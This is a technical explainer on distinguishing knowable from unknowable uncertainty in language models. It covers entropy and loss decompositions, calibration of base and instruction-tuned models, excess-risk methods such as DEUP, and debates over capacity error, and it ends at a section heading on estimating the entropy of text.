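# Separating knowable from unknowable uncertainty by comparing language models of different scale

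## What a language model's entropy mixes together

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, word fragments or single bytes, depending on the model. Users tend to read the output as confident when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and as uncertain when it spreads the probability over many. But the spread can have two different causes. The model may lack a fact, or fail to compute something, that would settle the next token, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Or several continuations may all be normal at that point in the text, which is called aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for a die). A better model would remove only the epistemic kind. One line of research tries to tell the two apart by comparing models of different scale, using a larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution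 of text.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference between knowable and unknowable uncertainty with two sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" has more or less one right continuation, so a flat distribution means the model doesn't know the answer. "Vänern is ___" might continue with "a", "the", "located" or "Sweden's", so a flat distribution is correct. A small model may well output equally flat distributions at both blanks.

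This mixing matters to anyone who wants to flag doubtful words in a model's output, because a tool that underlines every low-probability word would include some that give little reason for doubt. In a plain-language account of the same work, Ahdritz and colleagues imagine a model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" with a probability of 5% on "Finland", which is a warning sign. The same model might write "Sweden has beautiful lakes" with 5% on "lakes". There the low probability means little, because the other 95% may be on "landscapes", "cities" and "people", none of which conflicts with the lakes being beautiful.

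### Entropy, loss and the floor

Let X be the context and Y the token that follows it. After a particular context x, the model outputs a distribution q_x. The true distribution p_x gives the frequency with which each token would follow x in an unlimited supply of text from the same source. Nobody observes p_x for free-form text, because most long contexts occur only once.

The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is:

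H(q) = −Σ q(y) log₂ q(y), summed over all tokens y.

The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, 1 bit for two equally likely tokens and 2 bits for four. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Computing the entropy requires only the model's output.

The cross-entropy loss depends on which token came next. If the model gave that token, y, the probability q_x(y), its loss at that point is −log₂ q_x(y), which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and about 6.6 bits for 1/100. Pretraining consists of lowering the average loss over a large body of text.

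The loss splits into two parts, and the derivation takes one line. At a fixed context x the next token follows p_x, so the expected loss is −Σ p_x(y) log q_x(y). Subtract and add Σ p_x(y) log p_x(y):

−Σ p_x(y) log q_x(y) = −Σ p_x(y) log p_x(y) + Σ p_x(y) log [p_x(y) / q_x(y)].

The first sum on the right is H(p_x), the entropy of the true distribution. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p_x to q_x, which is the extra loss incurred by predicting with q_x when outcomes follow p_x. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Averaging over contexts gives

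L(q) = H(Y|X) + E KL(p_X ‖ q_X),

where E stands for the average over contexts and H(Y|X) for the average of H(p_X). H(Y|X) is the irreducible loss, or floor: no predictor that sees only the context can get below it, and its size for real text is a question of its own. The average KL divergence is the reducible loss.

"Irreducible" here means irreducible given the context. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) makes this explicit by adding a hidden state of the world behind the visible inputs. Conditioning on that state would remove some of the uncertainty that is irreducible given the inputs alone. For example, whoever wrote "Vänern is ___" probably knew the next word, and a reader who had seen the previous three pages would have a better idea of it than one who had seen only those two words. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on both the text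 and how much of it is visible.

### What calibration adds

The split is exact, but we can't use it yet because both terms on the right contain p. We do have the entropy of the model's own output, which calibration connects to the split.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies over all cases in which it makes the same prediction. For each distribution q that the model outputs, let c(q) be the frequencies with which tokens follow the contexts where it outputs q. The model is fully calibrated if c(q) = q for every such q. For example, a token that gets 70% under a given prediction comes next in 70% of the cases with that prediction. Weather forecasters have long applied the same standard to rain forecasts and call it reliability.

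Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use this to rewrite the loss. Within a group of contexts that share the prediction q, the average loss is −Σ c(q)(y) log q(y). If c(q) = q, that sum is simply H(q). Averaging over all groups,

L(q) = E H(q_X).

A calibrated model's mean output entropy therefore equals its loss. It also equals H(Y|q), the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who sees only the model's output. Someone who sees the context as well has the smaller uncertainty H(Y|X); seeing the output on top of the context adds nothing, because the output is a function of the context. The difference between these two uncertainties is by definition the conditional mutual information I(Y;X|q), the information about the next token that the context still holds once the output is known. Hence

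E H(q_X) = H(Y|X) + I(Y;X|q).

A language model's mean entropy is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic part is information that was in the context but is missing from the prediction.

When calibration fails, the loss acquires a third term:

L(q) = E KL(c(q_X) ‖ q_X) + I(Y;X|q) + H(Y|X).

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive this for the log loss as a case of a more general identity. They conclude that recalibration, which adjusts a model's output by a rule that depends only on that output, can reduce only the calibration term. Changing the mutual information requires changing the predictor itself.

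A calibrated model can still make uninformative predictions. A unigram predictor, for example, ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token in the language. It is perfectly calibrated because it makes only one prediction, and across all contexts the next token follows exactly those frequencies. Its term I(Y;X|q) contains all the information that context could contribute. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, similarly observes that a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is always reliable but not very informative.

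### Two kinds of context, one output

Suppose there are four possible answers, A, B, C and D. In half of all contexts, one answer is certain, and across those contexts each of the four is correct equally often. In the other half, all four are equally likely. The model gives each answer a probability of 1/4 in every context, so its entropy is the same in both halves.

The model is calibrated because it always gives A, B, C and D a probability of 1/4 each, and each comes up in a quarter of the certain contexts and a quarter of the open ones. Its entropy is 2 bits everywhere. On the open contexts, the true distribution also has 2 bits of entropy and the KL divergence is zero. On the certain contexts, the true entropy is zero and the divergence is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. Averaged over both halves, the floor and the reducible loss are 1 bit each.

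Any score computed from the output takes the same value on all contexts, so it cannot separate the two halves. A classifier built on such a score has an AUC of 0.5, which is pure guessing. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) Checking the outputs against real text does not help either, because the model gives probability 1/4 to whichever answer turns up, and the loss is therefore 2 bits on every token in both halves.

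Varying the share of certain contexts brings out how complete the failure is. All entries are in bits.

| Share of contexts with one certain answer | Output entropy | Measured loss | Calibration error | Floor | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model in the top row is as good as any model can be, while in the bottom row a perfect predictor would have no loss. But the columns that an observer could fill in from the model's outputs and the tokens that followed are identical in all three rows, and a longer test set would not change that. Telling the rows apart requires something that varies with the context in a way the output does not. A stronger predictor would provide this, and the model's internal activations might too, if they carry information that never reaches the output. Charpentier and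 Fernandes Machado suggest using a high-capacity reference model in place of the true distribution to estimate the information loss and the floor separately.

The example is extreme because each context has only one kind of uncertainty, whereas real contexts often have both. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability 0.9 after one context and 0.1 after another equally common one, and a model always gives "yes" a probability of 1/2. Each context then has about 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty, which add up to the model's output entropy of 1 bit.

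Real models do vary their output, and Ahdritz and colleagues found that the entropies of smaller and larger models are heavily correlated. A high entropy in the small model is therefore some evidence that the text allows many plausible continuations. But among tokens where the small model's entropy is about the same, that entropy can't be used to separate knowable from unknowable uncertainty. The identity for mean entropy also holds only for averages. At a single context, the output entropy can even be lower than the true entropy, so measuring ignorance point by point needs a separate definition.

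### How far base models are calibrated

All of this depends on the model being calibrated, and there is good reason to expect that of base models, which have been trained only to predict the next token. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 70% in some class of cases, but that token comes up only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60%, and scaling up the other tokens to match, would reduce the loss by about 0.03 bits per token in those cases. Training with cross-entropy loss should already have found such a simple improvement. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) proves an exact version of this argument. A model's confidence is calibrated if and only if no correction from a matching family of simple adjustments would lower its loss. We still have to assume that training finds all such easy corrections, but the assumption is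 mild because the model need not be anywhere near optimal overall. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the related argument that if rescaling the probabilities above some threshold would reduce the loss, the loss was not at a local minimum.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran the most direct test on 45 public checkpoints: ten from Pythia, eleven from DataDecide, thirteen from Qwen and eleven from Delphi. They kept each model fixed and fitted a correction that received only the model's prediction, not the context or activations. They fitted it on half of 96 passages of recent web text, scored it on the other half, and then swapped the two. If such a correction lowers the loss on unseen text, the model was miscalibrated by at least the size of the reduction.

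One correction had two parameters and adjusted only the probability of the top token. Its largest gain was 0.00031 bits per byte, or 0.044% of the loss, for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. It slightly increased the loss of the largest Delphi model. More flexible corrections, including a small neural network that could reshape the whole distribution, produced larger gains, but still less than 0.34% of the loss for any checkpoint. None of the Qwen models gained more than 0.00025 bits per byte.

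Reporting the gain from a correction as a percentage of total loss makes the models look better than they are, because most of that loss may be irreducible. It is fairer to compare the gain with the reducible loss. By the paper's central estimate of the irreducible loss, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model has roughly 0.25 bits per byte of reducible loss, and the best correction recovered about 0.3% of it. In the group's own character-level models, the largest gain was 0.68% of the reducible loss, at the smallest size, and gains mostly fell as models grew. The character-level result is probably the stronger evidence, because these models predict one of only 256 byte values, so a flexible correction has a real chance of finding whatever error exists.

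However, a small gain from a correction does not prove that the calibration error is small. The gain equals the true calibration error minus whatever the correction failed to fix, so it is only a lower bound on that error. For instance, the two-parameter correction cannot detect any mistake in how the model divides probability among tokens other than the one it ranks most likely.

Taken literally, the definition also fails to separate calibration error from missing information in a real model. The model outputs tens of thousands of probabilities, and two different contexts almost never produce exactly the same set. Each group of "all cases with the same prediction" therefore contains only one context, so c(q) is just the true distribution for that context, and the entire reducible loss counts as calibration error. The split is meaningful only if we group similar outputs together or, as these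 tests do, ask only whether simple corrections help.

Mean entropy equals the loss under a much weaker condition than full calibration. Temperature scaling raises all of a model's probabilities to a common power and renormalises them. The derivative of the loss with respect to that power, evaluated at the unmodified model, is the loss minus the mean entropy. The two are therefore equal exactly when no change of temperature would improve the predictions. In the tests by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the best temperature reduced the loss by at most about 0.0004 bits per byte. So for base models on ordinary text, mean entropy is close to the floor plus the reducible loss.

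The restriction to ordinary text matters. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) had base models from four families, with up to about 70 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs. It compared the models' entropy on their own continuations with their loss on the human originals. The two start out close, but the entropy climbs as the continuation gets longer, because small errors feed back into the context. On Wikipedia passages and stories, larger models did little better than small ones.

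Reasoning is another exception. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that all the base models it evaluated on mathematical reasoning had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after predictions are sorted into bins by confidence. By comparison, the Pythia and Qwen base models in the web-text tests had a top-token ECE between 0.004 and 0.017. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that base models were well calibrated when they answered at once but not when they reasoned step by step, although their models were underconfident. They measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed in meaning, which may explain some of the disagreement. In both studies, confidence in an answer at the end of a long derivation is a different quantity from the next-token probabilities used in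 the loss decomposition.

### After post-training

The calibration assumption generally fails for the models most people use, which have been further trained to follow instructions and please human raters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. Adding the chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the reply, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. The total increase varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion.

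*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same on 22,267 factual questions with short open answers. Across five pairs of models, ECE was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the base versions and between 0.262 and 0.400 for the tuned ones. Wrong answers given with a probability of 0.95 or more went from at most 104 per base model to between 560 and 2,061 per tuned model. The tuned models were 8 to 11 points less accurate here, which explains some of the rise in ECE but not all of it, since ECE rose by 24 to 36 points. Three tuned models given the same bare prompts as the base models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors, so the chat format isn't the main cause either.

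Calibration seems to depend more on the kind of post-training than on whether a model has had any. The argument for calibration still applies to supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which uses cross-entropy loss, but not to methods that optimise a preference or a reward. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base, supervised and preference-trained versions of one model and found the preference-trained version badly miscalibrated and the other two much less so. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise reports worse calibration after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. But Huang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning already lowers the entropy of the model's answers, and that preference training then widens the favoured answer's lead over the alternatives, which pushes wrong answers to extreme confidence.

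Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy while raising its loss on human text. An overconfident model's entropy is lower than its loss, and nothing in the output shows by how much, so the entropy no longer measures what the decomposition requires.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a model tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback that looked very miscalibrated until a single temperature of 2.5, used for every task, largely fixed the problem. The paper also warns that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could undo. Even a perfectly recalibrated model would still be like the one in the four-answer example, which is calibrated but has the same 2 bits of entropy on both kinds of context.

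## Excess risk as a definition of epistemic uncertainty

Mean entropy describes a model over many contexts, while excess risk measures what the model is missing at one context. Excess risk is the model's expected loss at that context minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could have there. Because it depends on the true distribution as well as the model's output, it can be large where the model is confident and zero where the model is unsure.

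In *DEUP* (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) defined epistemic uncertainty as excess risk and proposed a way to estimate it.

### Risk at a single input

Let f be a predictor, x an input, and ℓ(y, a) the loss from predicting a when the outcome is y. The pointwise risk R(f, x) is the average of ℓ(Y, f(x)) over the outcomes Y that could follow x. The Bayes-optimal predictor f* gives, at every input, the prediction with the lowest expected loss. It has access to the true distribution but not to the outcome, so it usually has some loss too. That loss, A(x) = R(f*, x), is the aleatoric uncertainty at x. The excess risk is

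ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x).

Under log loss, the best prediction is the true distribution p_x. Its risk is the entropy H(p_x), and the excess risk of predicting q_x is KL(p_x ‖ q_x), the divergence whose average is the reducible loss.

Squared loss gives a squared distance. Suppose the outcome is a number with mean μ and variance σ². Write Y − a as (Y − μ) + (μ − a), square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes because Y − μ averages to zero, which leaves

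E(Y − a)² = σ² + (a − μ)².

The best prediction is μ, its risk is σ², and the excess risk of predicting a is (a − μ)². For example, if temperatures on days like tomorrow average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, a forecast of 18 has a risk of 13, of which 9 is aleatoric and 4 is excess.

Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, an early version of the paper now titled *From Risk to Uncertainty*, cover both cases with one formula. A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss for which the true distribution is the only best prediction. Each such rule corresponds to a convex function G, and its excess risk is the Bregman divergence

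D_G(p ‖ q) = G(p) − G(q) − ⟨G′(q), p − q⟩,

which is the height of G at p above its tangent at q. If G is the negative entropy, this is the KL divergence. For the Brier score it is the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities.

The amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the loss we choose. Kotelevskii and Panov also work out the excess risk under zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top answer is right. If an answer is certain and a model gives it 51%, the model's excess risk is zero under zero-one loss but 0.97 bits under log loss.

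Excess risk is reducible in the sense that a better predictor could remove it while the input stays the same. Changing the input can remove some of the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) give the example of the question "Who won the race?", where part of this uncertainty would go away if the user explained which race they meant. They call this part specification uncertainty and separate it from the rest of the Bayes risk. On 1,000 pairs of intact and damaged questions, using a small Gemma model, their estimate of specification uncertainty picked out the damaged ones with an AUC of 0.78. Their estimates of epistemic uncertainty and of the remaining aleatoric uncertainty scored 0.52 and 0.54, close to guessing.

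### Three quantities at one token

It is easy to confuse excess risk with two related quantities. At a context with true distribution p and model distribution q, where the token y came next, the three are

- the entropy gap, H(q) − H(p)
- the divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which is the excess risk
- the realised loss difference, log₂ [p(y) / q(y)], which is the model's loss on the actual token minus the loss of the true distribution on it.

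For a calibrated model all three have the same average over contexts. At a single token they can be very far apart.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is certainly right, and a model gives 99% to the wrong one. The true entropy is zero and the model's is about 0.08 bits, so the entropy gap is about 0.08 bits. But the model gave the right answer a probability of only 1/100, so the divergence is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Judged by the entropy gap, the model has almost nothing left to learn, even though it puts nearly all its probability on the wrong answer.

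The table adds some milder cases. All values in the last three columns are in bits.

| Case | True probabilities | Model's probabilities | Entropy gap | Divergence | Realised loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, truth certain | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Confidently wrong | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Too confident about an open choice | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.53 | 0.74 | −0.85 or 2.32 |
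| Probabilities swapped | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 2.54 | 3.17 or −3.17 |

The entropy gap can be negative, and it can be zero for a model that is badly wrong. Neither can happen to the divergence. Writing out the definitions shows how far apart they are:

KL(p ‖ q) − [H(q) − H(p)] = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) − H(q).

The right-hand side is the model's expected loss at that context minus its own entropy. Calibration makes this difference zero only on average.

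The averages can still agree. Suppose the right answer is certain in each of 100 contexts, and the model gives 99% to one answer every time and is wrong once, so it is perfectly calibrated. The entropy gap is 0.08 bits in every context. The divergence is 6.64 bits in the context where the model is wrong and 0.014 bits in each of the others, which also averages to 0.08. More than four fifths of the reducible loss comes from that one context, even though the model is equally confident in all 100.

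The realised loss difference is also noisy. Its average over the tokens that could follow a context equals the divergence, so it works well for totals over a large body of text. But one context usually supplies only one draw, which can be misleading. In the last row of the table, one draw in ten makes the badly wrong model look 3.17 bits better than the truth.

### Predicting the error directly

Neither A(x) nor R(f, x) is visible at a single input, but the second is much easier to estimate. DEUP takes advantage of this. With a fixed training set, it works as follows:

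1. Train the main predictor f in the usual way.
2. Run f on held-out examples and record its loss on each one.
3. Train a second model e to predict that loss from the input, using squared error.
4. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the aleatoric uncertainty. The result, u(x) = e(x) − a(x), is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Each recorded loss is noisy, but a regression with squared error estimates the average loss at x, which is exactly R(f, x). The examples must be held out because f does better on examples it has trained on, and a second model trained on those lower losses would underestimate f's error on other examples.

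DEUP can also run while the training set grows, for instance when a system chooses which experiment to do next. It tests the current predictor on each new example before adding that example to the training data, so it needs no separate held-out set. But the predictor keeps changing, so old errors go out of date. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error model extra inputs that depend on the training set, such as an estimate of how much training data lies near x and a measure of model variance there.

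The way to estimate a(x), the part of the error due to noise, depends on the data available. If outcomes have no noise, a(x) is zero. If the same input can be tried several times, as with repeated laboratory measurements, the variance of the results estimates a(x) under squared loss. Otherwise, one can set a(x) to zero and treat the predicted error as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. That bound can still rank inputs correctly as long as the noise is about the same everywhere.

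Their image experiment tested the ranking. A neural network learned to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes and was then tested on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them. The error model was not trained on house numbers. The researchers trained temporary classifiers on eight of the ten classes and used the other two as unfamiliar inputs for training the error model. DEUP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the classifier's actual loss, compared with 0.381 for an ensemble of five separately trained networks and 0.287 for dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the output changes. With a larger network, the correlations were 0.465, 0.401 and 0.312. DEUP and the ensemble both had an AUC of 0.933 at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

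The advantage depended on the error model's inputs. Given only the image, it scored 0.352, worse than the ensemble. It scored 0.426 when its inputs were a density estimate, a variance estimate from another uncertainty method, and a flag for whether the image was already in the training data. That variance estimate alone scored 0.378, so learning to predict errors added about 0.05 to an existing method.

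DEUP estimated uncertainty better than the other methods when the task was to predict how well two cancer drugs work together. The data consisted of 1,385 drug pairs tested on one line of cancer cells. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.47 for DEUP, 0.30 for an ensemble and 0.14 for dropout. DEUP was still much too confident, though less so than the other methods. Intervals that should have contained 68% of the results contained 36% with DEUP and between 11% and 15% with the others.

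The remaining experiments used the scores to guide a search. On a ten-dimensional test function with many local peaks, a search guided by DEUP consistently found the highest peak, while one guided by the model's own variance got stuck. That result is based on only three runs. On the simple control task of balancing a pole on a cart, a DEUP agent learned faster on average than three other agents over five runs.

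Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract an aleatoric estimate above zero in any of these main experiments, because the test functions had no noise and no estimate was available for the images and drugs. The results are good evidence that a second model can learn to predict error, but they hardly test whether the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, many agents store past experiences and replay the ones where their predictions were furthest off. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* that, without the subtraction, such an agent keeps replaying random events because its error on them never goes away. They used an excess-risk definition to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately and chose experiences by a combination of both. This beat the standard method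 on a suite of 57 Atari games.

Free text is even harder because the noise isn't zero, contexts rarely repeat, and the noise is much higher after "Vänern is" than after "Vänern is the largest lake in". An error model trained on a language model's losses, with nothing subtracted, would give "Vänern is" a high score even if the language model's predictions there were perfect. In the earlier example with four answers, the loss was 2 bits on every token, so the error model would correctly predict 2 bits everywhere. All the information about which contexts were certain would have to come from a(x).

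### What different versions average over

DEUP's target is defined for one trained predictor at one input, and it averages only over outcomes. Two closely related quantities average over much more.

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, study how hard a learning problem is, whatever method is used to solve it. They assume that the true parameters W come from a known prior distribution. W generates n training examples Zⁿ, as well as a new input X and outcome Y. The minimum excess risk compares the best possible predictor that sees the training data with the best one that sees W:

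MER = R(Y | X, Zⁿ) − R(Y | X, W).

This excess risk is an average over true parameters, training sets, inputs and outcomes. Under log loss it equals the conditional mutual information I(W; Y | X, Zⁿ), which is the information that knowing the true parameters W would add about a new outcome Y, given its input X and the training set Zⁿ.

For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before any tosses, the best prediction is 50%, with a loss of 1 bit. Someone who knew the coin's true bias would have an average loss of 0.72 bits, so the minimum excess risk is 0.28 bits. It falls to 0.20 bits after one toss and 0.15 after two. Xu and Raginsky prove that minimum excess risk never rises with more data. They also prove that under log loss, for smooth models with d parameters, it eventually shrinks at least as fast as d/(2n) nats, where n is the number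 of observations. They left lower bounds as an open problem, which *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) addressed.

But 0.28 bits is an average over all possible coins. If the coin is fair, the 50% prediction has no excess risk. If it lands heads 95% of the time, the excess risk is 0.71 bits. We can use minimum excess risk to work out how much data a problem needs, but not which predictions of a particular model to distrust.

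Kotelevskii and Panov consider a single input and average over models instead. They start from a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over parameter settings that are plausible given the training data, which they approximate in practice with an ensemble. Since the true distribution is unknown, they substitute the ensemble's predictions for it, and there are several ways to do this. Suppose the ensemble has two members that give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5.

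- Treating each member in turn as the truth and each as the predictor, and averaging the divergence over all combinations, gives 1.27 bits.
- With each member as the truth and the average as the predictor, the result is 0.53 bits. This is the widely used mutual-information score known as BALD.
- With the average as the truth and each member as the predictor, it is 0.74 bits.
- Using the average for both gives zero.

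All four estimate the same excess risk from the same two predictions. Kotelevskii and Panov found that no version was consistently best, and argue that we cannot know in advance which one suits a particular input.

They tested the estimates on images, using ensembles of 20 networks. Excess risk was better than Bayes risk at detecting blurred versions of the training images, with AUCs of 0.88 against 0.84 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 against 0.71 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. It was usually worse at detecting images from outside the training classes. For example, when networks trained on CIFAR-100 were shown house numbers, excess risk had an AUC of 0.74 and Bayes risk 0.85.

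They explain that excess risk needs a true distribution to compare with. If a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, there is no correct probability that a picture of a pigeon is a cat. The same problem can arise with text that nobody would have written, such as a long garbled passage produced by a model, because the source then has no next-token frequencies.

A more serious problem with using an ensemble in place of the truth is that disagreement can only reveal errors that the models don't share. If both members give 99% probability to the same wrong answer, all four estimates are zero, while the actual excess risk is 6.6 bits.

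### Capacity error and training error

Some shared errors come from limits on what the models can represent. Let h be the trained model, h* the best model of its class, meaning the one with the lowest average risk among all those the architecture allows, and f* the Bayes-optimal predictor. With R now standing for risk averaged over inputs,

R(h) − R(f*) = [R(h) − R(h*)] + [R(h*) − R(f*)].

The first bracket is error from limited data or training, which Lahlou and colleagues call approximation uncertainty. It includes error from stopping training early or from an optimiser that fails to find h*. The second bracket is capacity error, which they call model uncertainty. A model class with capacity error is misspecified, because the Bayes-optimal predictor is not in it.

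For example, suppose that the next token is always A after one kind of context and always B after another, and that both kinds are equally common. A model too small to distinguish them can do no better than give each token 50%, so its capacity error is 1 bit. After training on a limited sample, it might instead give A 60% and B 40%, which adds an average training error of 0.03 bits.

Both brackets are nonnegative on average, but not necessarily in every context. Where A is correct, the imperfectly trained model has 0.26 bits less loss than the best model in its class, and where B is correct it has 0.32 bits more. The training error at a single token can therefore be negative, even though the total excess risk never is.

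### Is capacity error epistemic?

Not everyone agrees that capacity error should count as epistemic uncertainty. In the Bayesian tradition, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model in a given class is correct, and more data removes it. As data accumulates, the posterior settles on the best available model and its variance shrinks towards zero, but capacity error remains and looks just like noise. Xu and Raginsky's definition leaves out capacity error because the true parameters are always among those considered. They note that it would appear only if the model family or the prior were misspecified.

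A change that raises epistemic uncertainty under one definition can lower it under the other. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, observe that giving a learner a larger class of models increases its epistemic uncertainty, since more models then fit the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. If the only model allowed is a fair coin, the learner has no uncertainty about parameters, but it has 0.53 bits of capacity error, the part of the excess risk that no number of tosses can remove. If any bias is allowed, the capacity error vanishes, but epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense rises, because the learner is uncertain about the bias until it has seen enough tosses.

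Lahlou and colleagues reply that capacity error is reducible because we can use a larger function class. They add that the boundary is blurred for neural networks. Early stopping, regularisation and the optimiser all restrict which functions a network can reach, and this effective capacity depends on the training data. More examples from a region where the network is biased may therefore reduce the bias without a change of architecture.

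They also argue that ignoring capacity error is dangerous. In a small demonstration, they fitted a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model for curves, to points on either side of a gap. Its error bars failed to cover the true curve in the gap. After they added five points, the error bars shrank to almost nothing everywhere, and the model kept no record of its earlier errors. DEUP used those errors to detect that the original error bars had been too small. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured the share of language-model error that ensembles miss, likewise say that methods confined to one model family cannot detect capacity error.

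*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an available experiment could reduce, so whether uncertainty is epistemic depends on which experiments are available. The paper counts uncertainty from an ambiguous question as epistemic because the user could clarify the question. Vashurin and colleagues classify the same uncertainty as aleatoric because they hold the question fixed. The two positions are consistent because they make different assumptions about what may change.

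The wider definition seems better for comparing language models of different sizes, because training a larger model is the change under consideration, and often someone has already trained one. Someone checking a small model's output for mistakes also doesn't need to know whether a wrong name comes from too few parameters or too little training. But the Bayesian objection still has some force for someone deciding how to improve a model. High excess risk doesn't show whether to collect more data or build a larger model, and in the coin example with only a fair-coin model, more tosses wouldn't help.

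The wider definition is also awkward because its Bayes-optimal predictor has unlimited computing power. Suppose a text states a number too large for any computer to factor and continues with "Its prime factors are". The next token is certain given the context, so the entire loss there counts as reducible, even though no model anyone could build would reduce it.

### Learning uncertainty by minimising a loss

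Bengs and colleagues raise a different problem, how a model could learn to report epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary predictors learn probabilities from outcomes because the correct probabilities minimize expected log loss. Several popular methods, often called evidential deep learning, try to learn a distribution over probabilities instead. For a coin, such a model outputs a distribution over possible biases, and a wider distribution means more epistemic uncertainty.

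The usual training loss for these methods averages the ordinary loss over the biases in the distribution, which favors narrow distributions. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four tosses. Starting from equal belief in every bias, Bayes' rule gives a fairly wide distribution, whose average loss on the four tosses is 0.95 bits per toss. A distribution that puts all its weight on a 75% chance of heads has a loss of 0.81 bits per toss. Bengs and colleagues show that the minimum is always a single point at the observed frequency, so the model learns to report complete certainty whether it has seen four tosses or four million.

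This happens because the coin has one fixed bias, so the data contain no sample of biases from which to learn a distribution. Adding a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution prevents the collapse and can reproduce Bayesian inference exactly, but the prior partly determines the model's uncertainty estimate. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the analysis to regression and counts. They found further problems with identifying and reaching a solution, and concluded that the resulting scores measure uncertainty only in relative terms.

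Bengs and colleagues describe DEUP as a separate approach, and their result does not apply to it directly. Lahlou and colleagues respond that DEUP's error model takes information about the training set as input, as well as x. That should help when the training set changes. But the simpler reason DEUP avoids the collapse is that its error model learns from the observed losses on held-out examples. The average of those losses at an input is the risk that the model is supposed to predict, so it would be penalised for predicting low error everywhere if the held-out losses were high.

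Bengs and colleagues also hold that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth, because it depends on the learner's assumptions and prior knowledge. Excess risk avoids this objection by measuring how wrong the model is instead of how unsure it is. Given the text and the model's output, KL(p ‖ q) is the same whatever the model's prior was.

Held-out text provides a target for R(f, x) but not for the aleatoric term A(x), because a single continuation doesn't show how many others would have been normal.

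## Estimating the irreducible entropy of text

Nobody can measure the true entropy after a single context, but its average over a large body of text, called the floor, is easier to estimate. If an estimate of the floor is 0.1 bits too high, the calculated reducible loss of every model tested on that text will be 0.1 bits too low.

### Guessing and gambling

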